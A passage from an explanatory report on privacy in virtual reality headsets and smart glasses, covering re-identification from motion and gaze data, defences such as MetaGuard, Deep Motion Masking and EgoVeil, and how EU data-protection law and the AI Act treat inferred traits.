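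These incentives could change. Meta dominates sales of smart glasses and earns nearly all its money from advertising, and using sensor data will cost less if devices already collect it for other purposes. For now, the stronger evidence is about persuasive chatbots in general, so concerns about them apply to phones too.

Even on screens, the danger depends on what the AI is trying to change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the view that models are now very persuasive in an argument. But a field experiment from November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that settled political opinions are much harder to change in daily life. A choice between unfamiliar books is easier to influence because most people have no strong opinion about them.

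The same loop can also help people if its reward is something they want. A tutor could slow down when a student seems lost, using later test results as the reward, and a stress-management program could suggest a break when the user's heart rate rises. Wei and colleagues cite several systems that give wearable data to language models for such purposes. AI teachers in headsets are at an early stage. *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (2026) describes a 36-student trial of one with varied speech and gestures. The user of such a system has usually chosen its goal and can judge whether it is helping. However, a developer who earns money from time spent in the headset may still market the product as a tutor.

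### Scoring staff, pupils and soldiers

In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart was using a test in a virtual reality headset to help decide which workers to promote to middle management. Workers had to deal with an angry shopper, a messy aisle and an underperforming colleague, and the company considered how they responded. This does not show that Walmart scored anyone's gaze or emotions.

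In *XR User Tracking*, an article in the trade publication XR Today, Carter (2025) explains that sales training can record whether a trainee looks at a virtual customer and analyse which gestures seem most persuasive. Some suppliers claim their platforms can detect emotions from small facial movements, the voice and muscle tension. Carter does not name any employer that grades staff this way, and suggests that a training program may not need to log every gaze point.

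A gaze score could easily be unfair. Someone who finds eye contact uncomfortable, as many autistic people do, might score badly and still be good at selling. Trainees who knew how the score worked could also raise it by staring at the virtual customer. An employer could check whether the scores predict sales by comparing them with trainees' later results, but would have to do this before using the scores to decide who gets a job. Continuous scoring of ordinary work through smart glasses is still a forecast.

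The documented examples in education are mostly experiments. Bailenson and colleagues (2008), in *The Use of Immersive Virtual Reality in the Learning Sciences*, asked people to teach a virtual class and warned some of these teachers when they were neglecting a student. The teachers who received warnings spread their gaze more evenly. In this case the software gave its results to the teacher it was monitoring, who could use them to improve.

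In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, China, had children wear headbands that measured electrical activity in the brain and scored their concentration. The authorities halted the trial after a public outcry, according to The Guardian. The headbands were not immersive devices, and routine scoring of pupils through headsets is still only a possibility, but the episode shows that a school may be willing to use attention scores before anyone has established what they measure.

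Armed forces have a stronger case for monitoring, because a commander needs to know if a soldier is injured or exhausted. When Microsoft won a contract in 2018 to develop a headset for the US Army, Bloomberg reported that the Army wanted it to measure vital signs and check for concussion as well as provide night vision. The report does not show whether the headsets soldiers later wore had these features. There is no good public evidence that any army has gone further and used such data to judge a soldier's courage or loyalty.

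### How people behave when someone is watching

Employers often monitor staff hoping to improve their work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring slightly increased stress. Most of this monitoring used older methods, such as recording calls or computer activity. Headsets might give more useful feedback, but their suppliers should have to show that they do.

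People may also avoid lawful activities because they fear being watched, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Other events could have contributed, but the timing is good evidence that some readers stayed away out of caution.

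A similar chilling effect in headsets would require people to know what the devices can record, and many do not. Hadan, Wang and colleagues surveyed 464 people who had used immersive devices for *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024) and found that few knew sensors could pick up involuntary signs of emotion. Most participants had given up trying to protect their privacy, even when data collection made them uncomfortable, often because they believed they had already lost it on other devices. This is closer to resignation than to a chilling effect, and the survey did not test whether anyone behaved differently in a headset.

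Even people who understand the sensors have few ways to hide from them, because nobody can reliably stop their pupils from widening. A Wikipedia reader who fears surveillance can skip an article, and an employee in a recorded meeting can choose their words carefully, but a cautious headset user might have to stay away from a virtual support group or political meeting. An employee whose job requires a headset may not be able to stay away.

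## Altering the data to protect the user

Even when a wearer cannot avoid the sensors, software can alter the data before anyone else receives it. But a game needs the approximate position of the player's hand, so the software must hide the player's identity while keeping the movement data accurate enough for the game to work.

### Where protection can act

Ibragimov and colleagues sort 50 papers on defences by the point at which the protection takes effect:

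| Point of protection | Papers | Example | Attackers it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | 3 | Shoes that change the wearer's walk; a cover over the eye cameras | The platform, apps, other users, and people who obtain recordings later |
| On the live stream | 27 | Changing head and hand poses before apps receive them | Apps, other users, and people who obtain recordings later |
| On stored recordings | 20 | Changing game replays before a leaderboard publishes them | People who obtain recordings later |

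Protection applied before the sensors collect data is the only kind that works against a dishonest platform, but researchers have studied it least. It relies on the wearer, who may have to move unnaturally or give up features such as selecting things by looking at them. It also cannot block head tracking, because the headset needs it to function.

Software that protects the live stream must finish before the headset draws the next frame, which leaves about 11 milliseconds at 90 frames a second. It can use only the movements made so far, whereas an attacker can study a whole session afterwards. Software that protects stored recordings has no such time limit, but it cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, such as original replays from a leaderboard.

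### Differential privacy

Many defences add random noise to the data, and differential privacy is a way of stating how much that noise hides. A program M that adds randomness is differentially private, for a chosen number ε (epsilon), if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs. When a headset hides its own wearer's height, D and D′ are simply two heights the wearer might have. The formula limits how much more likely an output can be for one height than for the other.

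A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. At an epsilon of 0, every height is equally likely to produce a given output, so the output reveals nothing about the user's height. One height can be at most about 2.7 times as likely as another to produce that output at an epsilon of 1, and at most about 148 times as likely at an epsilon of 5. If an attacker starts out thinking that two heights are equally likely, seeing the output can make the attacker at most 73% sure of one of them at an epsilon of 1, but up to 99.3% sure at an epsilon of 5.

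The most common way to meet this limit is Laplace noise. It is usually small, and larger errors become steadily less likely. A single number, the scale, sets how widely it spreads and is also the average size of the error:

scale = range of possible values ÷ ε

This works because noise becomes e (about 2.7) times less likely with each extra scale length. The heights of the shortest and tallest possible wearers are ε scale lengths apart, so no output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one as for the other.

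Heights from 1.5 to 2.0 metres span a range of 0.5 metres, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise has a scale of 0.5 metres and the average error is as large as the whole range. At an epsilon of 5, the scale is 0.1 metres. An attacker could then usually distinguish a very tall person from a very short one, but not two people whose heights differ by three centimetres.

### When to draw the noise

A headset reports its height many times a second. If the software drew fresh noise for each frame, the picture would jump around, and averaging the readings would tend to cancel out the errors. Over a minute at 90 frames a second, the average of the 5,400 noisy heights would typically be within about one centimetre of the true average, even at an epsilon of 1.

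Differential privacy accounts for this with a rule called composition, under which the epsilons of repeated releases add up. At 90 frames per second, adding fresh noise to each frame with an epsilon of 1 gives a total epsilon of 5,400 after a minute, which guarantees practically no privacy.

The solution is to draw the noise once, at the start of a session, and use it throughout. If the software makes the wearer appear 12 centimetres taller, it keeps that offset until they leave, so an attacker who watches for an hour learns no more about their height than one who watches for a minute.

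The software then draws a new value for the next session, so an attacker cannot match two sessions by height. But an attacker who can already link the sessions through an account name or an internet address can average the heights. At an epsilon of 5, the average over 100 sessions would typically be within 1.4 centimetres of the wearer's real height. A constant offset also leaves the rhythm and shape of each movement unchanged.

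### MetaGuard

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) presents MetaGuard, which the paper compares to a browser's incognito mode. MetaGuard uses once-per-session noise and can hide height, arm length, room size and several other attributes. Users can choose how strongly to protect each one.

Ordinary Laplace noise sometimes gives absurd results. For someone 1.7 metres tall, at an epsilon of 1, about 61% of the noisy heights would fall outside the 1.5–2.0 metre range. MetaGuard uses a bounded version that redraws any value outside set limits and adjusts the noise so that the privacy guarantee still holds.

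For attributes with only two possible values, such as which hand someone prefers, the software uses a method called randomised response. It flips a virtual coin and gives the true answer if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. The output is therefore true 75% of the time and false 25%, a ratio of three to one, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1.

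Nair and colleagues built MetaGuard as a plugin for Unity, a widely used game engine. Because the plugin runs inside an app, that app still receives the user's original movements, and only the game's server and the other players get the altered version. Code in the headset's operating software could protect users from apps as well, but the researchers had no access to that software.

MetaGuard's developers repeated three earlier attacks and found them much less successful with MetaGuard running. They did not test whether players found the altered movements comfortable, relying instead on research showing that people in virtual reality can learn to control bodies unlike their own.

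### Deep Motion Masking

MetaGuard changes body measurements but not hand rotation. This is a serious gap, because *Deep Motion Masking* identified most of its 500 *Beat Saber* players from part of one hand's rotation. Simpler proposals also exposed rotation data. One sent only certain rotations, and another sent speeds instead of positions, but software can add up rotation speeds to recover the rotations.

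Nair and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to alter all 21 numbers for the head and hands together. They first trained two networks to compare pairs of 30-second recordings. One predicts whether recordings from two different players are of the same song, and was right 99.4% of the time. The other, the study's account-linking model, predicts whether both recordings came from the same player.

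These two networks then helped train a third, the anonymiser, which takes a player's movements and 32 random numbers and outputs altered movements. It was trained so that the first network would still recognise the same actions, while the second would attribute the movements to a different person whenever the random numbers changed. The software draws those numbers once per session, so a player appears to be the same stranger throughout a session and a different one in the next. A fourth network removes jitter that the anonymiser adds.

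To test the system, the researchers used three kinds of model to try to identify 1,000 players. An oblivious attacker does not know the data has been altered and trains the model on ordinary recordings, while an adaptive attacker knows the method and trains on altered ones. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Recordings | Attacker | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees | Neural network |
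|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 90.3% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | Oblivious | 57.4% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| MetaGuard | Adaptive | 79.5% | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep Motion Masking | Oblivious | 1.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Deep Motion Masking | Adaptive | 1.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The adaptive neural network was almost as accurate with MetaGuard as without it. An oblivious model relies on each player's usual height, so it makes errors when the height changes. A model trained on altered recordings relies on rotations instead, because height is unreliable in its training data. MetaGuard's mathematical guarantee remains valid, but it covers only the measurements that MetaGuard changes.

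Deep Motion Masking did far better but has no such guarantee, and a stronger attacker might defeat it. In these tests, the adaptive models trained on altered recordings from only one session per player. The code is public, so an attacker could run thousands of public replays through it with many different random numbers and train a new model to find what stays the same. The neural network's score of 0.1% probably also overstates the protection, because the anonymiser had trained against a network of the same design.

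### What masking does to the game

Nair and colleagues ran 1,000 masked replays through a simulator that calculates *Beat Saber* scores. On average, masking changed the angle of a swing by 4 to 5 degrees and the distance between the cut and the block's centre by 6.5 centimetres. Scores changed by only 0.7%. The researchers warn that errors of this size may be unacceptable in remote medicine or competitive games. The software added less than a millisecond of delay.

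The researchers also asked people to spot the masking. Each participant watched 12 sets of four replays and said which replay, if any, had been altered. Of the 182 people who gave usable answers, 149 had played *Beat Saber* for at least 100 hours. Participants marked genuine replays as altered 18% of the time, and masked ones only slightly more often. They detected MetaGuard, at its medium setting, nearly three times as often as Deep Motion Masking.

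Software was much harder to fool, and a trained classifier could tell masked movements from real ones almost every time. If only a few people used the masking, an observer could therefore pick out the people who wanted to hide.

So far the system works only for *Beat Saber*. The researchers expect the same design to work for other apps, but training it would require far more recordings than exist for those apps.

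It is also unclear how well masking hides traits. Nair and colleagues argue that an inference about somebody's health does less harm if nobody can connect it to a person. That is reasonable when the observer is a stranger in a virtual room, but not when it is a company whose customers log in, because the company can link the inference to an account. Research across the field also focuses more on hiding identity than on hiding traits. Of the 50 defence papers, Ibragimov and colleagues count 42 on preventing identification, six on hiding health information, and only one on hiding mental or emotional states.

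### Adding noise to gaze data

In *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019) added noise to summaries of eye movement. They argue that adding noise to raw gaze directions would be useless because an attacker could smooth it away.

Twenty people wore a headset and read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook for about ten minutes each. The software summarised each 30 seconds of eye movements as 52 numbers, such as the average length of a fixation. It then added noise to each number in proportion to its range, so that even an unusually slow reader would not stand out. Each summary adds to the total privacy loss, measured as epsilon, so the software kept only one in ten.

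The aim was to let a reading assistant recognise the type of document without revealing the reader. At an epsilon of 15, one model identified the right person 6.4% of the time, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Another still recognised the document type about 70% of the time, compared with a third from guessing. At an epsilon of 40, the first model identified half the readers.

The formula guarantees very little at an epsilon of 15, which allows one output to be more than three million times as likely for one person as for another. The evidence of protection comes from the experiment, where the identification model had trained only on clean data and so simulated an attacker unaware of the noise. Steil and colleagues did train a model on noisy data to predict readers' gender, and its accuracy fell almost to chance at the same epsilon, but the document model trained on noisy data was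 right only about 55% of the time.

The method also suits few purposes. Data summarised over 30 seconds may be enough for a reading assistant, but it cannot show which button someone is looking at.

### One open stream

Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, measured how much one unprotected stream gives away, using recordings of 38 people who explored virtual scenes in two sessions. To protect gaze, they replaced each reading with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds. To protect the head and hands, they used the parts of MetaGuard that hide height and arm span, at the strongest recommended settings. They trained a new model for each combination:

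| Gaze | Head and hands | People identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Not used | 62.5% |
| Protected | Not used | 10.0% |
| Not used | Open | 65.0% |
| Not used | Protected | 48.9% |
| Open | Open | 75.0% |
| Protected | Protected | 40.8% |
| Protected | Open | 72.5% |
| Open | Protected | 48.9% |

Smoothing worked very well on gaze data alone. The paper gives chance as 2.6%, or one in 38, but the researchers tested each model only on the quarter of participants they had left out of its training. Each model was therefore probably choosing among nine or ten people, so chance would be about 10% and the smoothed gaze data would be useless for identification.

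When the model also received unaltered head and hand positions, accuracy rose to 72.5%, almost as high as with no protection. An attacker does not need to know which stream the software has altered, because the model learns during training to rely on whichever data still distinguishes people.

The reverse combination, unprotected gaze with protected movement, let the model identify people less often, with an accuracy of only 48.9%. However, a model that used gaze alone was right 62.5% of the time. Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that the combined model gave too much weight to movement, which supplied nine of its eleven input channels. A more careful attacker would probably do better. Because there were so few people, the scores varied widely between tests, so small differences mean little.

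Apps can infer data that the device blocks them from accessing. For example, the *EyeSpy* study showed that an app that cannot request gaze data may still estimate gaze from rendering times.

### How researchers test defences

Most published results probably overstate how well defences work. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 of the 50 papers tested only oblivious attackers, who don't account for the defence, 11 tested only adaptive attackers, who do, and five reported both. In MetaGuard's results, the neural network's accuracy rose from 81% to 96% once it trained on protected data. An attacker could easily do the same, because anyone can install a privacy tool and record its output.

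Only 10 of the 30 papers on protection applied before sensing or to the live stream included a user study of its effects. Others measure delay, or how far the altered movement strays from the original.

The distance between the original and altered positions is a poor guide to what people will accept, according to *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026). In the study, 286 people watched *Beat Saber* replays altered by random noise, smoothing, or the removal of some time points, which shifted positions by 1 to 11 centimetres. Participants rated how inaccurate or delayed the movements looked, how much they trusted the protection, and whether they would share the result. Perceived accuracy, perceived delay and trust explained willingness to share much better than distance did, although distance still mattered. Earlier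 experience with virtual reality and privacy tools also affected participants' answers.

Part of that finding is unsurprising, since someone who says they trust a method will probably also say they would use it. But the point about distance is plausible, because five centimetres of jitter looks like a broken controller, while smoothing of the same size may only make the player look calmer.

The study assumes a leaderboard that checks each score against the original recording and then publishes only an altered copy. This avoids a problem with live protection in competitive games, where players could use software that lengthens their reach and claim it was for privacy. However, players would have to trust the leaderboard with the original recordings.

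### Hiding parts of a video

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *EgoVeil*, had 10 people record about six hours of daily life with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and mark whatever they wanted hidden in the footage. Their choices differed widely. Some wanted to hide the address labels on parcels, while others did not mind them. One person wanted to hide their leg shaking, which they considered a bad habit. Several preferred to cover a small detail, such as the label on a pill bottle, and leave the rest of the object visible.

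A fixed list of sensitive objects would miss many of these wishes, so EgoVeil tries to learn each wearer's preferences:

1. It divides a frame into regions.
2. A multimodal model describes what each region reveals, without knowing the wearer's preferences.
3. The software finds up to three similar regions that the wearer has already made a decision about.
4. A language model scores two options, keeping the region visible or masking it.
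5. If the scores are close, the software asks the wearer and remembers the answer.

The researchers trained the system on nine people's choices and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each person. The system masked 84% of the regions the wearer wanted hidden, compared with 8% for a general model given the whole task at once. About 42% of the regions the system masked were ones the wearer would have left visible.

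Missing 16% is a serious weakness, because one readable frame can reveal a bank card number. To save computation, the system also reuses its decision about a region for up to two seconds. If a phone screen changes from a map to a private message, the message could stay visible for that long.

New users would get much weaker protection. On the last fifth of each person's clips, the system masked only 25% of sensitive regions when it had no data about the wearer, but 92% when it had all their earlier decisions. Those results assume that the wearer had confirmed every earlier decision, which few people would do. Asking wearers about only the most borderline regions would help. When the system asked about the most borderline 5%, its own decisions would have been wrong for 40% of them, compared with 16% of regions picked at random.

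Masking made the videos somewhat less useful. Two models answered 150 questions about them, such as where the wearer had left a phone. With masking, one model's accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, and the other's from 55% to 52%.

Wang and Zhang ran all their tests on recorded video, and the system is too slow to run live on glasses. It also follows only the wearer's wishes, so it would hide a bystander's face only if the wearer wanted that.

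### Keeping the picture on the glasses

Processing a photograph entirely on the device would give it the strongest protection, but the best models are too large for glasses. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between the glasses and a phone or server. The glasses run the part of the model that turns a picture into lists of numbers. They then apply TGAP, a transformation from the team's earlier work that is meant to remove private details while keeping what the assistant needs. The photograph stays on the glasses, which compress the lists and send them to the phone or server, where a language model answers the question.

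Encryption alone would not achieve this, because the company at the other end has to decrypt the picture to use it.

The researchers asked the model ordinary questions about images, and also questions about private attributes such as location or income:

| System | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Private attributes inferred correctly | Time on the glasses | Data sent per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
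| No protection | 59.3% | 48.2% | – | 230 KB |
| TGAP at higher resolution | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.0 seconds | 230 KB |
| SAGE | 52.1% | 34.8% | 9.7 seconds | 8 KB |

SAGE made the data much smaller, but the model still inferred more than a third of the private attributes. The paper puts more emphasis on a stricter measure, how often the model's response contained the exact private value, which fell from 36.7% to 10.9%. But an attacker could also use a correct answer in different words, so the figures in the table are a better guide to the risk.

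SAGE's apparent advantage over the higher-resolution version may come partly from using less detailed pictures, since it also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly. The scores in the table come from asking the assistant's own language model. A company could mount an adaptive attack by training a separate model on the protected data, which might recover more private information.

The delay would frustrate someone waiting to hear what a sign says, and the 9.7 seconds cover only the work on the glasses, before the data reaches the language model. At that speed, the glasses could process at most about 370 images an hour, while an assistant that watches at one frame a second, as VisionClaw does, needs 3,600. A sensor in the glasses also warmed by 6.2°C during a request, and the researchers let the glasses cool between requests.

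When Li and colleagues tried SAGE with four other families of models, it kept 71% to 96% of the answer quality of the higher-resolution version. They measured answer quality on ordinary computers and speed on the glasses, so they have not yet timed a complete exchange from question to answer. They also say such protection does not replace recording lights, consent or limits on how long companies keep data.

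### Filters inside headsets

Eye and face data are easier to filter on the device because they consist of a few numbers per frame. *Meta-Guardian* (Sood, Selvaraj and Qu, 2025) describes a filter for the Quest Pro that works before an app stores or sends anything. The filter calculates features such as blink rate and expression strength, and uses a small model to assess whether they could reveal biometric information. It then removes the sensitive signals or lets them through. Before any signal goes to a server, a prompt lets the wearer allow all, some or none of it.

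Removing a signal gives stronger protection than adding noise to it, but the features that depend on it stop working. If a wearer blocks gaze data, for example, their avatar can no longer make eye contact. The wearer may also have to answer many consent prompts, and people who see too many tend to agree without reading them.

A bigger weakness is that Sood and colleagues built the filter as a kit for developers to add to their apps. The kit would help honest developers avoid collecting too much data, but dishonest ones could leave it out. A filter in the headset's operating system would cover every app, as Apple's restriction on gaze data does. Only the headset maker can install one there, and MetaGuard's developers point out that headset makers currently have little incentive to do so.

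## How existing law treats these inferences

A law could give headset makers a reason to filter what apps receive. Legislators wrote most of the rules that now apply to immersive devices with websites, fingerprint readers and telephone taps in mind. The outcome depends on the data, on who uses it and on what they use it for, as four cases show:

- A game company keeps a logged-in player's motion telemetry and later uses it to guess whether the player has a mental health condition.
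- A shopping app records how long a customer looks at each product and guesses what they want to buy.
- Smart glasses compute the faceprint of a stranger on a train.
- A wearer asks an assistant about a street scene, and the glasses send first-person video of it to a model in the cloud.

### Personal data in the EU

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", even if it is not sensitive or correct. Pose readings stored under a player's account are personal data, and so is a note that the player is probably depressed. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because an assessment of someone relates to that person. A model's guess about a player is hard to distinguish from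 such an assessment.

Recordings without a name can also be personal data. The explanatory recitals of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation include "singling out" a person as a means of identification, and list cost, time and available technology as factors in judging whether someone is identifiable. *Beat Saber* replays posted under nicknames are probably personal data on this test, since Nair and colleagues showed that someone with earlier recordings of a player could pick out that player. The recitals also mention technological developments, so a recording that nobody can link to a person today could become personal data as models improve.

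Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A researcher with ten seconds of an unknown player's movement might therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the operator of the leaderboard that supplied the clip would still be covered.

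Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, the performance of a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. A headset cannot draw a scene without head poses, so the contract with the player justifies processing them. Inferring the player's mental health is not needed to draw the scene, so the company would need a separate legal basis for it. The company also could not take data collected for the game and use it for an incompatible purpose unless the player consented or a law allowed it.

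The shopping app is in a similar position. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes predicting someone's interests and preferences. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Meta could not rely on its legitimate interests to personalise advertising without users' consent. Customers can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing.

### When movement becomes biometric data

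The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Companies may process this data only under listed exceptions, and the most relevant here is explicit consent. Biometric data counts as a special category only when someone uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

That purpose is a further condition on a definition of biometric data that is already narrow. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, breaks the definition into four criteria. The information must be personal data, result from specific technical processing, concern physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm unique identification. Behavioural characteristics include movement and gaze.

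The same poses can therefore move in and out of special protection:

| What the game company does with the poses | Status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Draws the player's avatar | Ordinary personal data |
| Matches them against banned players to catch one who has opened a new account | Biometric data used for unique identification, so specially protected |
| Guesses that the logged-in player is left-handed | Ordinary personal data |
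| Guesses that the logged-in player has depression | Specially protected as health data, but not as biometric data |

A platform that already knows who its customer is can skip the identification step and so avoid the biometric rule. The customer's protection then depends on what the platform infers.

According to a recital, photographs likewise count as biometric data only when software processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification. First-person video sent to a cloud model is therefore usually ordinary personal data, although it may reveal sensitive facts in other ways, but a faceprint computed from one frame to identify a stranger is specially protected.

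This creates a problem even for glasses that name only people who have agreed, because the glasses must scan everyone to find them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a closely parallel example in its 2019 guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs had consented, but the Board considered the system unlawful unless every other guest it scanned had also consented. On this reasoning, deleting unmatched faceprints immediately would not make the scan lawful.

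A company cannot easily avoid the EU's rules on sensitive data by using pictures from the web. The rules make an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but it would not cover a photograph posted by a friend. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, a face-search company, €30.5 million in 2024 over a database built from online photographs.

### Sensitive facts that a company works out

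In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required certain people to declare their interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes how the authorities published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that a spouse's name can be special category data, even though it is not sensitive in itself, because a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. Pinsent Masons' *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be ‘special category’ data* explains that the ruling covers data from which someone could learn a sensitive fact through an "intellectual" operation such as comparison or deduction.

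Two later judgments bear directly on unreliable models. In *Bundeskartellamt*, the Court said that special protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data because the medicines were probably for the buyer, even though they might have been for someone else.

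A game company therefore could not defend its guesses about players' mental health by showing that they are often wrong. The label "probably has a mental health condition" would be health data for every player it flagged, even if most of them had no such condition.

Data from which nobody has inferred anything yet is harder to classify. Headset accelerometers can record a pulse, so raw readings could reveal a heart problem to someone with the right model. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* objects that the 2022 ruling, taken to its logical conclusion, would make almost any information sensitive, and notes that European regulators have disagreed about whether merely using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. If all motion data were health data, every virtual reality game would need explicit consent or another exception to run. A court would probably avoid that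 result by considering what the company does or could realistically do with the readings, but the Court of Justice has not decided this question for headsets.

### Wearers and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to an individual engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Someone who films a birthday dinner with smart glasses and keeps the video therefore needs no legal basis and does not have to give the guests a privacy notice.

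The Court has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a woman who published information about fellow church volunteers on a web page open to anyone. In *Ryneš* (2014), a homeowner had fixed a camera under his eaves after attacks on the house. The Court held that his use of the camera was not purely personal because it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite.

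A wearer who records a street is filming a public space, as the fixed camera in *Ryneš* did, but a tourist's short clip differs from a camera that runs all day. Continuous recording by an AI assistant is closer to *Ryneš*. The household exemption is even harder to claim for someone who scans strangers' faces on a train, though a hobbyist could argue that the scanning was only for personal use. Wearing the glasses for a job falls outside the exemption altogether.

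The GDPR's exemption for household activities can cover a wearer but not the company behind the device. According to a recital, the regulation applies to those who "provide the means for processing personal data" for such activities. If a wearer sends a street scene to a cloud model, the company running the model must still comply. Its duties are heaviest if it decides to use the footage for its own purposes, such as training AI.

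Bystanders may struggle to use these rights. They have a right to information about the processing, but the GDPR makes an exception where providing it would take disproportionate effort. They can ask for a copy of the footage or for its deletion, but must first work out which company has it. The company may then be unable to find them in the footage, and according to a GDPR recital, it need not collect extra information just to identify someone making a request. A bystander could supply a photograph to help, but someone seeking deletion would then be giving the company a clear picture of their face.

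### Changes to the GDPR in 2026

The GDPR's text on these points has not changed, though several amendments are pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. One amendment would have established that data isn't necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. A company analysing telemetry labelled with code numbers instead of names might then have escaped the GDPR more easily. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

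The member states largely agreed. By late May their draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including this one, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would let organisations use sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models, subject to added safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Final negotiations could not start until the European Parliament agreed its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October.

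### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates what AI systems do with data. It defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not allow unique identification. Gaze and facial movements can therefore count as biometric data even when a company uses them only to guess how a logged-in person feels.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a headset could detect that a crane operator is tired and warn them. Software may also detect a smile, provided it does not infer happiness from it.

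The European Commission's guidelines on the bans (2025) treat inferences from facial expressions, posture and movement as biometric, but not inferences from the content of written text. One of their examples of a banned use is a school inferring students' interest and attention. Eye tracking that only checks where students look during an online exam is allowed, because it does not infer emotion. Emotion recognition is also allowed for helping someone practise a skill, if the results are not shared with the people who decide on promotion. A sales-training headset could therefore tell a trainee that they seem nervous, but the employer could not use that result to decide whom to promote.

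The ban does not cover shops, so the shopping app may try to infer its customers' emotions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes software that infers intentions, which arguably covers software that guesses whether somebody wants to buy a sofa. If so, the shop must tell customers that the system is operating. This transparency duty has applied since August 2026.

The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Software that infers sexual orientation from pupil size would be illegal. The list omits age, sex and health, so the ban does not cover most of the traits researchers have inferred from movement. The ban also has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully obtained biometric datasets and for some police work.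 Some features that are only an accessory to another service, such as a filter for trying on glasses, fall outside the Act's definition of biometric categorisation.

The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. This would stop a company from indiscriminately scraping faces from the web for use with its glasses. The ban does not clearly cover faces that the glasses record, since footage from a moving wearer is neither an internet image nor CCTV in the ordinary sense. A wearer who submits one stranger's picture to an existing search service is not building a database, and the Act's duties for users of AI exclude purely personal use.

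Police face stricter limits than private wearers. They may not use live face recognition in public spaces to enforce the law, except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first.

### High-risk duties arrive later

The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces as "high-risk". It does the same for remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and AI that evaluates students or monitors workers' performance. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

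These duties were due to start in August 2026. On 7 May, the Council and the Parliament provisionally agreed to delay them (Legance, *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The uses listed above now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, but the bans still apply.

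Until the Act's accuracy and documentation duties begin, a company can sell emotion-reading software to shops without meeting them, although the GDPR still applies. The delay may also have lasting effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Illinois's list of identifiers

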